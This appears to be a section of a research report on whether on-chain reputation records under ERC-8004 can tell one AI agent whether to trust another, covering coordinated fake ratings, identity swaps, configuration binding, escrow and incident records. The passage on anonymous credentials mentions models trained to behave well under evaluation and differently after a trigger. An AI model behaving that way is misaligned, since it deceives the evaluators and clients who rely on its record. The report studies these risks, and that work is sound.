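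Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a payment system for software agents. The others may have paid another way or used a free service, but A cannot tell whether they did.

### Coordinated reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs tokens to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They didn't count programs as funders, since a program may send money on behalf of unrelated people.

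Shared funding is evidence of coordination but doesn't prove it, since two strangers may have bought their first tokens from the same exchange. The behaviour of some groups is harder to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 reviewers funded by a single source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. They rated only 312 agents and gave the same score, 70, in 73% of their ratings. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. An honest monitoring service might also rate agents automatically from several accounts, but a reader who took those accounts for independent reviewers would still count one opinion many times.

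Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BSC and barely changed it on Base. The bigger problem is that most rated agents on BSC and Base have only flagged ratings, so a careful reader should treat them as newcomers.

Flagged ratings also make genuine ones less useful to anyone who can't tell them apart. In the worked example at the start of the report, each cooperative act multiplied the odds that B was a reciprocator by 4.5. Suppose a good rating from a genuine client is equally informative, but 92.6% of ratings are good regardless of conduct. A good rating then raises the odds by only 5.5%, and A would need 28 of them to learn as much as from one genuine rating.

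Submitting a rating costs about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. The typical paid agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, far more than a rating costs but still very little. They did not examine whether false ratings had caused anyone to lose money.

### An independent count

OB-David (2026), in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, studied only Ethereum, up to 9 June. About 95% of registered agents had received no feedback, which agrees with Xiong and colleagues' figures for the same chain. Registered agents seldom rated each other. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts. OB-David takes this as a sign that people still drive the system, although agents can use ordinary accounts too.

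More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David suspects this is because they had more opportunities to receive feedback. A reader asked whether agents might be evaluating one another off the blockchain. OB-David thought this likely, given Ethereum's high fees, and noted that Base had much more feedback. Xiong and colleagues' results weaken the point about Base, because over nine tenths of the ratings there came from flagged reviewers.

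### Why a true record may not predict behaviour

Even if every rating of B is honest, its owner can replace the language model, rewrite the instructions or give B new tools without changing B's ID number. The owner can also sell the identity, along with its ratings. Ethereum's *ERC 8217* describes an arrangement in which control of an agent passes to a new holder while the ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same, so a reader who checked only that record would miss the change.

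In the stag hunt at the start of the report, A put the chance that B was a reciprocator at 92% in a population where half the agents were. If there is a 30% chance that B's owner has since replaced it with a random draw from the same population, the chance that B is a reciprocator falls to 79%. The chance that B cooperates falls from 84% to just under 76%, barely enough to justify hunting with it. If a replacement is more than 32% likely, A should take the hare. The calculation assumes that owners make changes at random, but an owner who wanted to exploit a good record would make the change just before a valuable job.

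In the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer objected that ratings would look unreliable because an agent's output differs from one run to the next. Random variation is not a serious problem in itself. The reciprocators in the example also cooperated only 90% of the time, and such a rate can be estimated from a record as long as the rate stays the same.

The opposite problem arises when one model runs under many names. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index's finding that most of the agents it listed relied on models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. If fifty agents share a model, a failure by one may be a warning about the other forty-nine, even though their own records don't show it. But their instructions and tools differ, so A can't simply pool their ratings.

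A record may also cover the wrong task. A hundred good ratings for translation are little evidence of how an agent would manage money. Tags could separate the two kinds of work if reviewers used them consistently. An agent's scores on different blockchains can also be unrelated, even for the same period. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found practically no correlation between their scores. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which left little variation to compare.

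### The argument that reputation cannot work

Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. Their paper, presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, lists eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The rated party must keep a lasting identity, behave consistently, interact repeatedly and suffer from a bad reputation. New identities must be hard to obtain. Others must be able to observe what happened, remember it and learn from it.

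People roughly meet these conditions because each has one body, which they can't copy or discard. A language-model agent is a collection of replaceable parts, and a change of instructions can give it a different character. Its model doesn't learn from punishment during use, and its operator can wipe or edit any memory stored outside the model. Anyone can also run more copies of the agent. Hu and colleagues compare the problem to the difficulty courts have had in assigning responsibility to people with dissociative identity disorder, who still have only one body each.

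Hu and colleagues conclude that ratings would do harm, because users would trust highly rated agents with more important tasks and operators could use the score to avoid responsibility. They want operators to restrict and monitor agents during tasks, instead of having clients rate them afterwards.

The argument is strongest on identity, where the ERC-8004 data support it, and weaker on punishment. An agent can avoid a penalty it has never suffered if it can foresee the loss. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gossip made the models more helpful without changing their weights. The models were prompted to care about their long-run payoff. A deployed agent would need a similar goal, and an operator who keeps the agent's earnings has a reason to provide one.

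A record can also be useful without deterring anyone, as the credit bureau in Guatemala was before borrowers knew about it. If B's record is bad, A can avoid B, even if B is incapable of caring about its record. Hu and colleagues accept that records might support this kind of statistical reliance, but think changes to agents degrade it too much.

Hu and colleagues also write that cooperation collapses when new names are free, but Friedman and Resnick show that imposing dues on newcomers can sustain it. Hu and colleagues also cite Cheng and Friedman's result that no useful reputation measure can both be immune to Sybil identities and treat all identities alike. The result doesn't rule out counting only reviewers the reader already trusts, because that treats identities differently. However, most newcomers to ERC-8004 have no such reviewers to start from.

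Hu and colleagues agree that reputation can work among language-model agents under controlled conditions. They attribute the success of RepuNet, which Ren, Fu and colleagues tested, to lasting identities, stable agents and the absence of attackers. Whether a registry could create similar conditions among strangers remains in dispute.

### Holding operators to account

A registry can attach the record to the company or person who runs the agent. An operator can't shed its history by changing a prompt, and it loses business if it swaps a good agent for a bad one. But the record is then less informative about any particular agent, and a newly launched agent may be distrusted because of its operator's past, as members of Tirole's groups were.

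Hu and colleagues accept that this works as long as each agent has an identifiable operator. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for something they neither understood nor controlled. Some agents already control their own funds on a blockchain, and an abandoned one might have nobody responsible for it.

But A doesn't have to deal with such an agent. If enough clients insist on a known operator, or on a deposit that a wronged client can claim, honest operators have a reason to identify themselves. Hu and colleagues also describe a legal proposal by Arbel and colleagues for an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run but people would own. It could hold property, and a wronged client could sue it.

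### Tying a record to a version

A registry could instead attach ratings to a particular version of an agent. Hu and colleagues favour *configuration binding*, in which any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that would show which configuration is running without revealing its details.

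How much of the configuration to include is an open question. An agent that learns from its work will always be a newcomer if every new memory counts as a change, but if only the model counts, the operator can rewrite the instructions without resetting the record. Resetting the record after every change also discards useful evidence, since a small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged. A could instead use the old version's record as its prior for the new one, and give that record less weight after larger changes.

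*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes letting an agent prove privately that it runs an approved model and that its score exceeds a threshold. An operator who rents a model from another company would probably need that company's help to prove which version it was using. Even a perfect proof would not show that the model behaves well. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well under evaluation and differently once a trigger appeared. Such a model could earn an excellent record and then behave differently without any change to its configuration.

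### Proof of a transaction

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a completed payment or a confirmed task. Feedback files in ERC-8004 can already include proof of payment, but only about 0.6% of ratings on Base do. Requiring proof would exclude comments like the one about agent 14645.

Proof of payment doesn't show that the client's opinion is honest or that the two parties are independent, because one person may control both accounts. Xiong and colleagues therefore combine it with other measures, such as limiting the influence of each funding source, using the median rating and giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. They haven't tested this combination. Weighting by payment would make it harder for an agent to earn trust on many tiny jobs and then cheat on a large one, but it would also give rich clients more say over an agent's reputation.

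### Checks that reduce the need for trust

In the *ERC-8004* thread, another contributor suggests *escrow*. The client deposits the payment with a program, which releases it only after an agreed check, such as a trusted third party repeating the job.

Suppose agent A would pay agent B 10 for a job worth 14 to A, and a failure would waste time worth 1. If A pays in advance, it gains 4 if B succeeds and loses 11 if B fails, so it should hire B only if success is more than 73% likely. With escrow and an accurate check, A loses only 1 if B fails, so the threshold drops to 20%. A record too weak to justify paying in advance may therefore be strong enough to justify hiring B through escrow. Escrow makes A less dependent on predicting B's conduct, much as contracts did for the models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments.

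Escrow suits jobs whose results are easy to check. It wouldn't protect A if B leaked a confidential file while completing the task correctly. To reduce such risks, B's operator could limit what B can access and stop it when it does something unexpected, as Hu and colleagues recommend. But they acknowledge that nobody has studied how their proposed safeguards would work together in practice.

### Identifiers and incident records

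Several groups have proposed identifiers that carry more information than an ERC-8004 number. Hu and colleagues describe one proposed by Chan and colleagues (2024), which is like an aircraft's tail number and would come with safety certificates, the deployer's name and a history of incidents. Other proposals would use digital credentials from recognised issuers, or show which person had authorised an agent to act. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* addresses a narrower problem. It describes one agent on three blockchains, with three numbers, three scores and no on-chain proof that they belong to the same agent.

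*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a standard for security checks on agents registered under ERC-8004, including checks of their code, websites and wallets. Ethereum's standards process has marked the text as final, but that is not evidence that anyone uses the standard.

| System | What it would tell a new partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 identity and reputation registries | An agent's number, its owner's description and its ratings | In operation since early 2026 |
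| ERC-8004 Validation Registry | Whether an independent party confirmed the agent's work | Specified, but not in operation on the three chains by May 2026 |
| ERC-8126 | Results of security checks | Final standard, extent of use unclear |
| Chan and colleagues' identifiers | Deployer, safety certificates and past incidents | Research proposal |
| ACTA | Proof of an approved model and a minimum score | Proposal |
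| TAP | Which identities on different chains belong to one agent | Proposal |

Linking an agent's identities across chains would give partners a longer record, but Xiong and colleagues warn that it could also spread false ratings from the least secure chain to the others. They recommend making each chain's ratings reliable first.

A shared incident record could help even partners who distrust ordinary ratings, since they may learn more from one confirmed theft than from many favourable reviews. But somebody would have to confirm each incident. In the *ERC-8004* thread, a developer describes a program that settles disputes about an agent's computations and writes the outcome to both the Validation and Reputation Registries. Such a procedure can't settle every kind of complaint. Each report would also need to identify the model version, instructions and tools in use at the time, so that people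 could be warned about other agents built the same way.
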